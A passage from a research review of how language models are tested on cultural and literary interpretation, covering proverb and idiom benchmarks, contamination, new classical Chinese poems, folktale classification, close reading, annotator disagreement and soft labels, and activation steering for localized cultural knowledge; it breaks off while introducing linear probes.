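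More recent tests use proverbs in conversation. *MasalBench* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2026) contains 1,000 short Persian dialogues in which the second speaker answers with a proverb. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the dialogues, which were then checked by hand. One proverb is "soup uneaten, mouth burnt", which Iranians say of someone who is blamed without having benefited. Models had to choose the speaker's purpose from four options, which included a literal reading, a plausible mistake and something irrelevant. All eight models scored between 0.90 and 0.94, and when they were wrong, they usually chose the plausible mistake.

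The same models did much worse at choosing which of two English proverbs matched a Persian one. They scored between 0.65 and 0.79, where guessing would give 0.50. The wrong option often resembled the Persian proverb in wording or imagery, so a model that had learned the meaning only roughly could easily choose it. In the dialogues, however, the first speaker's remark gives a reader clues even if she doesn't know the proverb. The proverbs were also well known and came from a reference book that explains them. High scores on the dialogues could therefore come from any of the three abilities.

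*WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on proverbs without the dialogue. The collection, from November 2026, has 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, many of them Arabic dialects. In one task, models explained proverbs in English, and native speakers rated the explanations of 310 proverbs. In another, models assigned each proverb to one of 20 categories, such as "Luck & Chance". In the third, they had to produce an equivalent proverb in another language.

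| Model | Explanation (rating, maximum 1) | Category (F1) | Equivalent proverb (exact match) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.786 | 0.348 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.697 | 0.325 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.641 | 0.322 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.552 | 0.289 | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.3% |

Chafik and colleagues conclude that fluency in many languages does not yet bring a robust understanding of culture. The explanations partly support this, but they also show that the better models know what many proverbs mean. The other two columns are weaker evidence. When two native speakers categorised the same proverbs, they agreed only 56% of the time on average, so no model could be expected to match the answer key every time. Gemini 3 Flash matched it 35% of the time. The last column counts an answer as right only if it matches the listed proverb exactly, but a language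 may have several proverbs for one lesson. In English, "don't count your chickens before they hatch" and "don't sell the bear's skin before you've caught the bear" both warn against premature confidence, and a model that gave the one not listed would get no credit.

The ratings varied widely by language. Italian scored 0.76 and Luxembourgish 0.43, while Hindi and Kashmiri scored lowest. But each language or dialect contributed only about ten proverbs to this part of the test, and reviewers rated only their own, so one strict reviewer could have lowered a language's rating. Reviewers also deducted marks for filler such as "This proverb means", which is unrelated to understanding.

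### Has the model already read the answer?

Contamination means that a model's training text includes material from a test. Researchers usually worry that the questions and answers have leaked. With famous literary works, a model can have an unfair advantage even if the questions are new, because so many introductions, reviews, lecture notes and study guides already discuss these works. A model that explains a symbol in *Hamlet* may be summarising four centuries of criticism.

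One way to check is to see whether the model has memorised the text. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, did this with a collection of 64,660 idioms in six languages. They gave each model an idiom without its last word ("every cloud has a silver ...") and counted the idiom as memorised if the model could supply the word. Separately, the model had to choose the idiom's meaning from five options. It got credit only if it was right three times with the options in a different order, which someone guessing at random would manage less than 1% of the time. These are GPT-4o's results for four of the languages:

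| Language | Correct on memorised idioms | Correct on other idioms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Chinese | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 83.3% | 72.9% |
| Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% |

Memorisation helped models interpret idioms, but GPT-4o did well without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with inference, since the words of some idioms hint at the meaning. Someone who had never heard "paint a rosy picture" could probably work out the meaning, but not that of "kick the bucket".

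However, a model can know what an idiom means without being able to complete it. The researchers collected their idioms from websites and e-books, so the training text may well have included the definitions too. Memorised idioms are also probably more common, and if so, models have seen more examples of how people use them. The test is better evidence that a model remembers some wording than that it has never read an explanation.

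### New poems in old forms

A more direct solution is to use texts too new to have any commentary. For *Neo-Classic*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,406 poems by 30 living poets, mostly students and young scholars from university poetry societies. The poems follow the strict classical Chinese rules for tone, rhyme and the pairing of lines. The researchers compared how well models performed on these poems and on Tang and Song poems, which are about a thousand years old and widely available online.

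The models included Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they had to identify a poem's author or match the two halves of a couplet, their accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower on the new poems than on canonical ones, while human experts did about equally well on both. This is good evidence that the models' success with the canon depends partly on familiarity. The experts' steady scores make it unlikely that the new poems were simply harder, and about four-fifths of the new poems deal with traditional themes such as parting and landscape.

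The task of identifying authors differs somewhat between the two sets, though. A model may know a lot about the Tang poet Du Fu, but it can learn about a student with a pseudonym only from the few sample poems in the prompt. The couplets make a fairer comparison because neither set requires knowledge of the author.

In the hardest task, models had to put the eight shuffled lines of a poem back in order. There are 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right. Most models scored near zero. With expert guidance in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro reached 36%, compared with 48% for the human experts, which requires some grasp of how such poems develop.

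But all these tasks test form and wording more than symbolism. In classical Chinese poetry, a willow branch conventionally suggests parting, because people broke one off to give to a departing friend. A model might match a line about willows with its partner because both lines name a plant in the same position, without connecting the willow to parting.

*Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (2026) tests meaning more directly. Poets judged ChatGPT's interpretations of their own poems, and more than 73% matched what the poets had intended. ChatGPT did worst on "poeticity", roughly what makes the text a poem. If nobody had published commentary on these poems, the result is some of the better evidence that a model can work out what an unfamiliar text means. However, fluent writing may have swayed the poets, as it could have swayed the researchers in the fasting study. A safer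 test would have the poets write down their intentions first and would mix in interpretations by human critics. A poet's intention is also only one standard for judging an interpretation, and some critics would reject it.

### Folktales and newly devised categories

Bamman and colleagues' 2024 comparison of established and newly devised categories is also partly about what models have read. Each prompted model received a description of the categories and ten examples, while the conventional classifiers trained on about 200 to several thousand labelled texts. The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each type on six of the ten tasks.

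| Task | Best prompted model | Best trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folktale type (70 types) | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Genre of fiction | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Stream of consciousness, or not | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| New technology introduced, or not | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Story recalled, imagined or retold | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Haiku, or not | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The prompted models matched or beat the trained classifiers on the first three tasks, which use categories that scholars have discussed for decades. They did much worse on the next two, which use categories devised for particular studies. We would expect this if models rely on published discussion of a category.

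Haiku are a problem for this explanation, because the form is among the best known in poetry, yet the trained classifiers did much better. Perhaps the classifiers learned regularities specific to that collection of poems. The recalled, imagined and retold stories are also an odd case, because their labels record how people produced them, so even a careful human reader might do badly. The pattern is real, but two or three tasks on each side are too few to show that novelty causes it. Halterman and Keith (2026) argue in *What is a protest anyway?* that analysts who use language models for labelling still need to think hard about how they define a category, and this advice applies whether the category is old or new.

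GPT-4o's excellent result on folktales could be due to contamination, meaning that its training data included the answers. Folklorists number tale types in a standard international index, and when the researchers searched Google for the opening of one tale, the results included its type number. To test for memorisation, they hid the five least predictable words in each text and checked whether the model could supply at least four. GPT-4o managed this for 12% of the folktales, but it was no better at classifying those than the others. The researchers point out that this only tests whether the model has memorised the text. It could have memorised a tale's type without memorising the wording.

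A second experiment in the same paper lets us compare GPT-4o's reading of a group of tales with the folklorists'. This time the researchers gave GPT-4o tales sorted into numbered groups, without the names or descriptions of the types, and asked what distinguished each group.

One of the groups was type 113A, which depends on the belief that a hidden people live alongside humans and have their own kings, families and bereavements. In these tales, a man on his way home hears a voice or meets a stranger who tells him to pass on the news of a death. When he repeats the message at his fireside, a creature in the house, often the cat, cries out and vanishes. The creature is one of the hidden people, and the man has been sheltering it. Folklorists group the tales by this sequence of events, even though the creature may be a cat in one country and a troll in another.

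GPT-4o gave two distinguishing features, that "supernatural beings like trolls or witches play a significant role" and that the stories often have rural settings. Both are true of a large share of European folktales. The model left out the message, the death and the creature's departure, so its description would not help anyone recognise another tale of this type. It gave almost the same description of type 726, in which a traveller asks an old man for a night's lodging and the man refers him to his father, who refers him to his own father, and so on.

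So GPT-4o could match tales to the experts' types when it had the descriptions, but it failed to find the defining pattern itself. This looks like a gap between recognising an interpretation and working one out, although the second task was also much harder in other ways. It asked for the features of 70 groups at once, from a prompt that contained as many tales as would fit. GPT-4o also described type 700, the Tom Thumb tales, as being about a tinker who finds treasure, which suggests that it had mixed up which tales belonged to which type. Giving a current model one group at a time would be a much better test of whether it can work out why the cat's departure is important.

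### Close reading

University literature courses teach close reading, which means working out meaning from details of wording. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) turned this practice into a test, *KRISTEVA*, with 1,331 multiple-choice questions. They started from 49 exam essays by students on an introductory course and dropped any graded below 80%. GPT-4o extracted the students' claims, which became the right answers, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the wrong ones.

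The questions fall into three groups. Some ask about style, such as which rhetorical device a line contains and its purpose. Others ask which outside historical, biographical, cultural or literary context is relevant to the passage. The rest ask how a device and a context are connected. The questions about context come closest to testing whether a model can supply what a text leaves unstated, including the earlier works it alludes to.

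| | All questions | Choosing a relevant context | Matching a device to a context | Explaining the connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 64.7% | 37.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 64.8% | 43.9% | 85.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.8% | 67.6% | 47.0% | 91.0% |
| Three PhD students (average) | 65.6% | 69.3% | 52.8% | 78.2% |
| Guessing | 25.5% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 23.1% |

Sui and colleagues report that models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks. They compare the best model on each task with the best of three PhD students on that task. Each student answered only a small sample of the questions, so the highest of their three scores will often be high by luck. If we use the students' average instead, they beat the best model on only three tasks (identifying a device, choosing a context, and matching the two), tie on one and lose on seven. The fairest conclusion is that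 the models, which date from around 2024, did about as well as the PhD students on this test.

It is less clear what the test measures. Of three PhD students asked to pick the most significant device in a passage, one agreed with the answer key 75% of the time and the other two never did. That choice is a matter of judgement, and the key records the judgement of whichever first-year student wrote the essay.

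Contamination is also hard to rule out. The models can't have read the essays, which were unpublished, but the passages came from works covered in the course. Critics have written a great deal about such works, and first-year students often repeat the standard interpretation. As the researchers acknowledge, the models may also have had an advantage because a language model wrote the wrong answers (CQ-Bench has a similar weakness). An easy way to test how much the models rely on either advantage would be to ask the same questions without the passage. For now, the results show that models can recognise a reasonable interpretation, which is easier than producing one.

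### What is the moral of the story?

Asking for a story's moral avoids the problem of multiple choice, because the reader has to put an interpretation into words. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same 14 stories. The stories were Wikipedia plot summaries of novels, each from a different country, and the researchers machine-translated each one into the study's 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people from a country matching the language wrote a short moral, giving 588 morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from that country would.

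The researchers measured how similar two morals were by comparing their vectors. On this measure, the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini were closer to the human answers than the human answers were to each other.

A bland answer would achieve the same result, so this doesn't show that the models interpret better than humans. Imagine the human answers as points scattered around a centre. The average squared distance between two of the points is twice the average squared distance from a point to the centre, so an answer at the centre will be closer to the human answers, on average, than they are to one another. Wu and Piper likewise interpret the larger models as approximating the centre of a varied set of readings.

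Wu and Piper's main finding is that the morals most models gave for stories varied less from language to language than the morals people gave. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper take the lower variation as evidence that models flatten cultural differences.

The evidence for flattening is weaker than it looks, because people's answers varied mostly between individuals rather than between cultures. The similarity between the morals two people gave was 0.42 when they spoke different languages and about 0.01 higher when they shared one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The study also compared answers from many people with answers from a single model, and 14 answers from one respondent will naturally be more alike than answers from 14 people. A better test would sample many answers from the model in each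 language, then check whether answers in the same language are more alike than answers in different languages, by about as much as people's are.

The paper's sample morals for the Korean story suggest that the models and the human readers drew different kinds of lessons. GPT-4o's morals were about sacrifice, such as "Self-sacrifice can bring great love", and so were Gemini's. Two of the human readers, one writing in German and one in Dutch, wrote "Fate takes strange paths" and "Fate always finds you." The models' morals are advice on how to behave, while the two readers' morals describe how the world works, which is closer to cosmology. Neither reader was an expert on Korean literature. The researchers chose these examples because each pair was similar, so they don't show how common the contrast is.

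The rest of the data gives some support to the idea that people write morals that recommend nothing more often than models do. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with any of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o gave none of these labels to 36% of the human morals, but to only 3% of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 5% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller.

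In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, people from the same countries still preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition. They also slightly preferred human morals from their own culture to those from elsewhere. Much of GPT-4o's advantage may come from its morals being polished and general, since a moral that fits many stories is hard to object to. Ordinary readers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether a model has noticed what is particular to a story. The poets' approval of ChatGPT's interpretations calls for the same caution.

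## When experts disagree, what counts as a correct reading?

Experts usually judge interpretations better than ordinary readers do, but they often disagree with each other. Most tests of interpretation handle this with an answer key that records one expert's view or the majority view of several.

An answer key can count a defensible reading as wrong. At the United Nations, a speaker for the Maldives said that environmental decline was "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used this speech in a task of coding whether climate change is presented as a matter of international security. Their codebook treats threats to a country's existence as a borderline case but doesn't specify how to code them. If the key's answer is "no", a model that answers "yes" loses a point for a reading that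 the codebook allows.

Discarding the answer key has the opposite risk, that a careless reading can be excused as a difference of opinion. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of English texts by whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

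Four annotators gave one pair of texts three different labels. They later agreed that one label was a mistake and another was sound, but they still disagreed about the third. In the first text, the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and in the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had written that the second text followed from the first, but all four later rejected this. Two had answered "neither" because the first text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted that reason. The fourth had called the pair a contradiction and later changed her mind, but two colleagues still thought her original reason made sense.

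Annotators took back at least one label on 188 of the 500 pairs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two coders), rose from 0.35 to 0.69 once the researchers removed labels that most of the other annotators had rejected. Some of the rise was inevitable, since removing unpopular labels leaves more agreement among the rest. The researchers had also picked pairs that earlier annotators disagreed about, so mistakes may be rarer in ordinary material. But even after the checks, the pairs kept an average of 1.28 labels each, so some had more than one acceptable answer.

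### Models and people find the same texts difficult

Nakamura and colleagues asked whether models disagree with people more than people disagree with each other. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, independently used codebooks to decide whether each text contained a particular concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. Thirteen models did the same task with the same codebooks. The oldest was Mistral 7B, from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

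| Average agreement (alpha) | People with each other | Models with people, except Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven studies where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers sorted the studies by how well people agreed, so any study in which the three people happened to agree unusually badly was likely to end up in the second row. This sorting makes the models look slightly better than they should in the second row and slightly worse in the first.

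People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. In the seven more reliable studies, the models' average agreement with a third person was about 0.89 when the other two people agreed about a text, and 0.66 when they disagreed. The researchers then recruited specialists with doctorates for two of the topics, climate security and fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed most, compared with the 50% expected if two people answered yes or no at random.

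This is better evidence than the ritual study's correlation of 0.61 between human agreement and model scores, which was based on only six features. It suggests that a model could score low on an interpretive feature such as psychological discomfort, which a single expert may have coded, because the feature is hard to code.

But readers can also disagree because none of them has the background the text assumes. Three political scientists and a language model, given a page about an unfamiliar ritual, might all be guessing, and their answers would vary as much as if the page were ambiguous. This explanation is less likely for climate security and fiscal policy, where specialists who knew the subject still disagreed. The ritual study had no comparable check by people who knew the cultures well.

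Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. When the three people coded political content in documents about international crises, a clearer codebook raised their agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new codebook and had coded the same texts before, which probably helped. The models had neither advantage, yet several reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the new codebook. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with it, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complicated.

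### An expert who did not know who had coded what

Agreement doesn't show which of two readings is better. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) therefore had an expert compare human and model coding blind. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages from school conversations between educators and an AI system, using 72 codes for what the educators were trying to do. They could give each message more than one code.

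The researchers measured agreement between two coders as the number of codes they shared, divided by the number of different codes they used between them. If one coder chose "grading" and "feedback" and another chose "feedback" and "unit planning", they shared one code out of three and scored 0.33. On average, pairs of people scored 0.52, while a model paired with a person scored 0.30.

The models had done badly by the usual standard. An education researcher who had also taught in schools then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing their source. In the 515 human–model comparisons where she had a preference, she chose the human set 265 times and the model's 250 times. She preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 58%, but the older GPT-4o in only 40%.

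The people's three rounds of discussion and record of borderline decisions may partly explain why they agreed with each other more. The models had only the prompt, which included definitions the people had written. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately avoided such discussions in their study, and people had no overall advantage.

The results for individual codes are more informative. This table gives the share of disputed uses of a code that the expert endorsed.

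| Code | Applied by a person | Applied by a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiered scaffolding (help adjusted to pupils' levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating summative assessments (such as final tests) | 75% | 21% |
| Special education | 64% | 64% |
| English language skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |

On 15 codes, the expert strongly favoured the people over the models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to intentions that the educators implied but did not state. This fits the idea that models have trouble with unstated background. But the expert favoured the models on another 12 codes where agreement between models and people was low, including "inquiry and deep questions". Low agreement on an interpretive feature can therefore mean either that the models read too much into the text or that the people missed something.

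Any single row calls for caution. The expert typically saw about 18 disputed uses of a code, and she judged whole sets, so a code could win or lose because of the codes beside it. More importantly, there was only one expert. She considered both sets adequate in just 3% of comparisons, which might mean that one set was better nearly every time, or just that she had firm opinions. A second expert could have shown which. Without one, her preferences are another answer key, although a fairer one because she judged people and models in the same way.

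### Values in interviews from China

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ethnographic work. The researchers used 12 two-hour interviews, translated into English, with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and family life. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, picked out the values that mattered most to each person. The researchers grouped these into Schwartz's ten basic values and used the experts' votes to find the top three for each interview. The interviewees rarely named their values, so the experts had to infer them, and the experts agreed with each other only modestly (alpha 0.39).

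The researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five, which gives a realistic upper limit for a model. They also tested four open-weight models, none close to the best models of late 2026.

| | Choosing the top three values (F1, out of 100) | Ranking them (overlap, out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert against the others | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
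| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Qwen scored 56.6, close to the experts' 58.2. Picking three values at random would score about 30, so DeepSeek's small model did worse than guessing. Ranking the values separated the experts from the models more clearly. The ritual study had no expert score for its interpretive features, so the models' low scores there may be less bad than they look.

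Kostina and colleagues also tested whether models were uncertain about the same values that divided the experts. They asked each model about each interview in eight ways, varying the prompt and whether the model received the whole transcript at once, and measured how much its answers changed. The correlation between the variation in Qwen's answers and the experts' disagreement was only 0.46. Llama's answers varied far less than the experts', so they were consistent on questions where informed people differ. DeepSeek's answers varied about as much as the experts' overall, but mostly on values other than those that divided the experts.

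Rewording a prompt is a rough substitute for asking another person, and 12 interviews is a small sample. Still, a model can match the answers experts prefer without identifying which of those answers are doubtful, and an F1 score would not show this.

All four models also chose "security" much more often than the experts did. The researchers say the models may have detected something the experts overlooked, or may have a bias from training. The questions about anxieties and family problems could also have prompted a lot of talk that sounds like concern with security. Having the experts reread those passages would help show which explanation is right.

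### Keeping disagreement in the answer key

One response to these problems is to record the disagreement in the answer key. A "soft label" gives the share of annotators who chose each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict such labels. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". Four people rated how sarcastic the reply was from 1 to 6, and gave it 1, 1, 2 and 3. The soft label is therefore 0.5 for a rating of 1, 0.25 each for 2 and 3, and zero for the rest.

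The competition scored predictions on such scales by how far the probability would have to move to match the label. A model that was certain of 2 would be off by

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75

while a model that was certain of 6 would be off by

0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25

If the answer key were the most common rating, 1, both models would be equally wrong. This kind of scoring would also have been fairer to models that rated a ritual's emotional arousal one point away from the expert's rating.

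*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when the uncertainty is real, the distribution of answers is itself the correct target for training. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies how to find arguments that leave a premise or a conclusion for the reader to supply, offers some evidence that this matters for unstated meaning. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, so majority votes often recorded that no such argument was present. A model trained on majority votes found 61% of the implicit cases in the test, and one trained on soft labels found 71%. The training method also differed in other ways, so the soft labels may not explain all of the improvement.

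Soft labels record the share of annotators who chose each answer, so they are coarse when there are few annotators. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba sarcasm dataset, had three people label each item, so the share who saw sarcasm could only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. The annotators disagreed on 16% of the items. The ritual study had only one expert for most features, so it could not have used soft labels for those features.

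Averaging experts' answers also hides whether they disagree with each other or are each unsure. If one elder is certain that a mask represents an ancestor and another is certain that it represents a trickster, the soft label is 50–50, just as it would be if both elders thought the two equally likely. Soft labels preserve mistakes too, because they count every vote. If three of ten annotators misread a sentence, a model gets credit for giving their misreading a probability of 30%.

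Researchers who only need a total can sometimes avoid choosing between readings. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting the feature as absent from every ambiguous text, then as present in all of them. If fear is clearly present in 30 of 100 rituals, clearly absent from 50 and debatable in 20, then between 30% and 50% of the rituals involve fear. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it may be too wide to be useful, and it is too narrow if the researchers miss some ambiguous cases.

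### Errors, support and plausibility

Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, observe that two literary scholars can prefer different readings of a story and still agree that both are well argued and that the text contradicts some other reading. They propose that experts separately judge three aspects of a model's interpretation: whether it contains identifiable errors, such as invented evidence; how well it connects accurate evidence to its conclusion and deals with alternatives; and how plausible the conclusion is.

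Their example is "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. Madam Bæk, an old housekeeper, travels by carriage to Copenhagen in a terrible winter. The narrator says she looks around the city to form an opinion of it, as she would of the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation. The streets "were not paved with gold or chrysoprase", but she accepts them as they are. What does the allusion contribute to the portrait of Madam Bæk?

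Hershcovich and colleagues suggest two readings. One connects the heavenly city with Madam Bæk's failing health and approaching death, and the other emphasises the gentle comedy of an old woman inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. The full story, available from Project Gutenberg Canada, supports both. Madam Bæk has recently fainted, and her friends expect to bury her before spring. Just before the allusion, the narrator imagines her at the gate of heaven, confident that if she behaves correctly, others will too, a passage that is both funny and about her death.

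Here is how the three judgements might apply to four answers. The answers and the ratings are invented.

| Answer | Errors | Support | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She tells the toll collectors that she has reached the new Jerusalem. | Invented event | None | Very low |
| She is devout, because the phrase comes from Revelation. | None | Weak: ignores the narrator and the ordinary streets | Low |
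| Her arrival anticipates her death, as her illness and the gate of heaven suggest. | None | Strong | High |
| The narrator is gently teasing her, since she judges even heaven by her own standards. | None | Strong | High |

Anyone writing an answer key would have to choose between the last two answers, while graders without a key might accept the first. A scholar who finds the comedy more important can still give the reading about death full marks for support. Experts need to rate the plausibility of these two readings separately because both can be true. If they had to divide 100% between them, a higher rating for death would mean a lower one for comedy.

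Experts could then test the model with further evidence. They could point out that Madam Bæk seems to recover somewhat after fainting, which counts against the reading about death. A good reply might note that Blixen describes her as more rigid, as if she had frozen. A model that immediately gives up its reading is probably just agreeing with the expert. They could also show the model the rest of the story, where Madam Bæk has come to report that a man whose family heard he had been hanged is walking about the house. That strengthens the connection with death, and a reader who saw only the paragraph about the streets could not know it.

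Hershcovich and colleagues present this as a proposal and acknowledge that someone needs to test whether experts can make the judgements reliably. A scholar may well find more support for a reading because she already likes it. Blixen is also famous enough that a model might repeat published criticism, so the researchers recommend including less familiar works.

The method will be harder to apply to rituals. Most of the evidence about Madam Bæk is on the page, where any scholar can check it, but the evidence for an interpretation of a mask may be something an elder learned as a child and the ethnographer never wrote down. An evaluator who doesn't know it could reject a good reading as unsupported, so the evaluators would need to include people from the community. The evaluators would also need to say which of their judgements depend on knowledge outside the text.

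### Thick description at scale

If models can produce well-supported interpretations, they could interpret far more material than scholars have time to read. Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*. They argue that governments, hospitals and social media companies rely on thin descriptions because numbers are easy to standardise. A hospital can count readmissions much more easily than it can record what being healthy means to each patient.

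Kommers and colleagues contrast this with Bronisław Malinowski's account of the Kula, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A list of the transactions would make little sense, because the objects mattered as signs of achievement and standing. Explaining that used to require a skilled human writer. They think that language models can now do some of this explaining, so that large organisations could use descriptions that include context. A model would write a codebook for each new situation and apply it, and professional coders would check a sample.

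This is an argument rather than an experiment, and they say no one has yet shown when models can write thick descriptions that approach human ones. Their practical suggestion also produces numerical scores, such as 0 to 3 for how strongly something is present. Checking those scores against human coders would bring back the problem of the answer key, unless the coders could record more than one acceptable reading. They would presumably want to allow that, since they insist that meaning has no single source of truth.

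They list several ways the plan could go wrong. A system might apply one culture's standards everywhere, and its fluent descriptions could make this harder to notice. If the plan succeeded, a government could use the system to interpret its citizens' private lives. Neither danger is a reason to think models can't produce thick descriptions, but the first is a reason to have people from each culture check those descriptions.

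Another objection is that a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Hershcovich and colleagues raise this about interpretations. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues raise a similar worry about codes in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). They tested 46 models on 150 invented interviews with refugees and found that several coded about as reliably as experienced people, but they warn that a model can reach the right code by matching a keyword. If a refugee says that guards turned her family away from the water point, a model might code this as a need for water because it contains the word "water", and miss that she is describing discrimination.

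Whether an explanation describes how a reading was reached matters more for some purposes than for others. A critic's essay may not describe how she arrived at her reading, and we can still judge whether her evidence supports it. We can judge a single interpretation by a model in the same way. But anyone who plans to use a model on thousands of texts needs to know whether it will work on the next one, and a good explanation is weak evidence of that if the model relied on something else.

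Researchers can test a model's stated reason for a reading by changing the evidence. If the model's explanation is that the new Jerusalem suggests death because Madam Bæk is ill, removing her illness from the story should lower its confidence in that reading. If its confidence doesn't change, the illness was probably not the reason, and the model may be relying on the general association between heaven and death or on text about Blixen in its training data.

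## Do models hold cultural knowledge that they fail to use?

A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score on a test of Iranian politeness when researchers translated the same scenes into Persian, so it had knowledge that it wasn't using in English. If this is common, low scores on tests of cultural interpretation are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text than they seem.

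### Knowledge that appears when someone names the country

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

They call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, they used questions with two options, one American and one local. A common name "here", for example, might be George or Sergey. In the implicit version, the only hint about the place is that the question is in Russian. In the explicit version, the question is in English but begins with a sentence such as "I live in Russia." The gap is the difference between the two:

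gap = P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | question in the local language)

Across seven models and questions about places where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps (22 points for Gemma 2 27B, compared with 35 for the 9B version). Replacing the sentence of context with one local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, still removed much of the gap.

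So the models knew which names are common in Russia. It is less clear that they failed to use this knowledge, because someone who writes in Russian about names "here" might live in Chicago. When the prompt didn't name the country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which seems sensible. Some of the gap therefore comes from ambiguous questions.

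Naming the country also has drawbacks. Models wrote stories from 24 prompts, 30 times each. The stories were more alike when the prompt named the country, and a language model acting as judge found them more stereotyped.

The researchers looked for a way around this inside Gemma 2 9B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that stated the country, then subtracted the average for the same prompts without it:

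v = average(country stated) − average(country not stated)

This resembles how sociologists found a gender dimension by subtracting "woman" from "man", but it uses whole prompts instead of single words. In a method called steering, the researchers then added a multiple of *v* to the model's activations while it answered questions that did not state the country. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer.

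| Questions | Country not stated | Steered | Country stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Questions generated by OpenAI's o1-preview | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an earlier test | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering worked well for cities but hardly at all for CulturalBench. A vector computed only from the questions about names worked about as well on the other sets, except for cities, where it raised the score to 67%. This vector seems to encode something like "answer for the local setting" rather than particular facts. The steered stories were also more varied than those written with the country stated, and the judge rated them less stereotyped.

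### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. Unlike steering, probing does not change the activations.

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations for "Väinämöinen", the hero of the Finnish epic *Kalevala*, contain the information that he is Finnish. We collect the activations for many mythological names, label each name with its culture, and give each culture a score:

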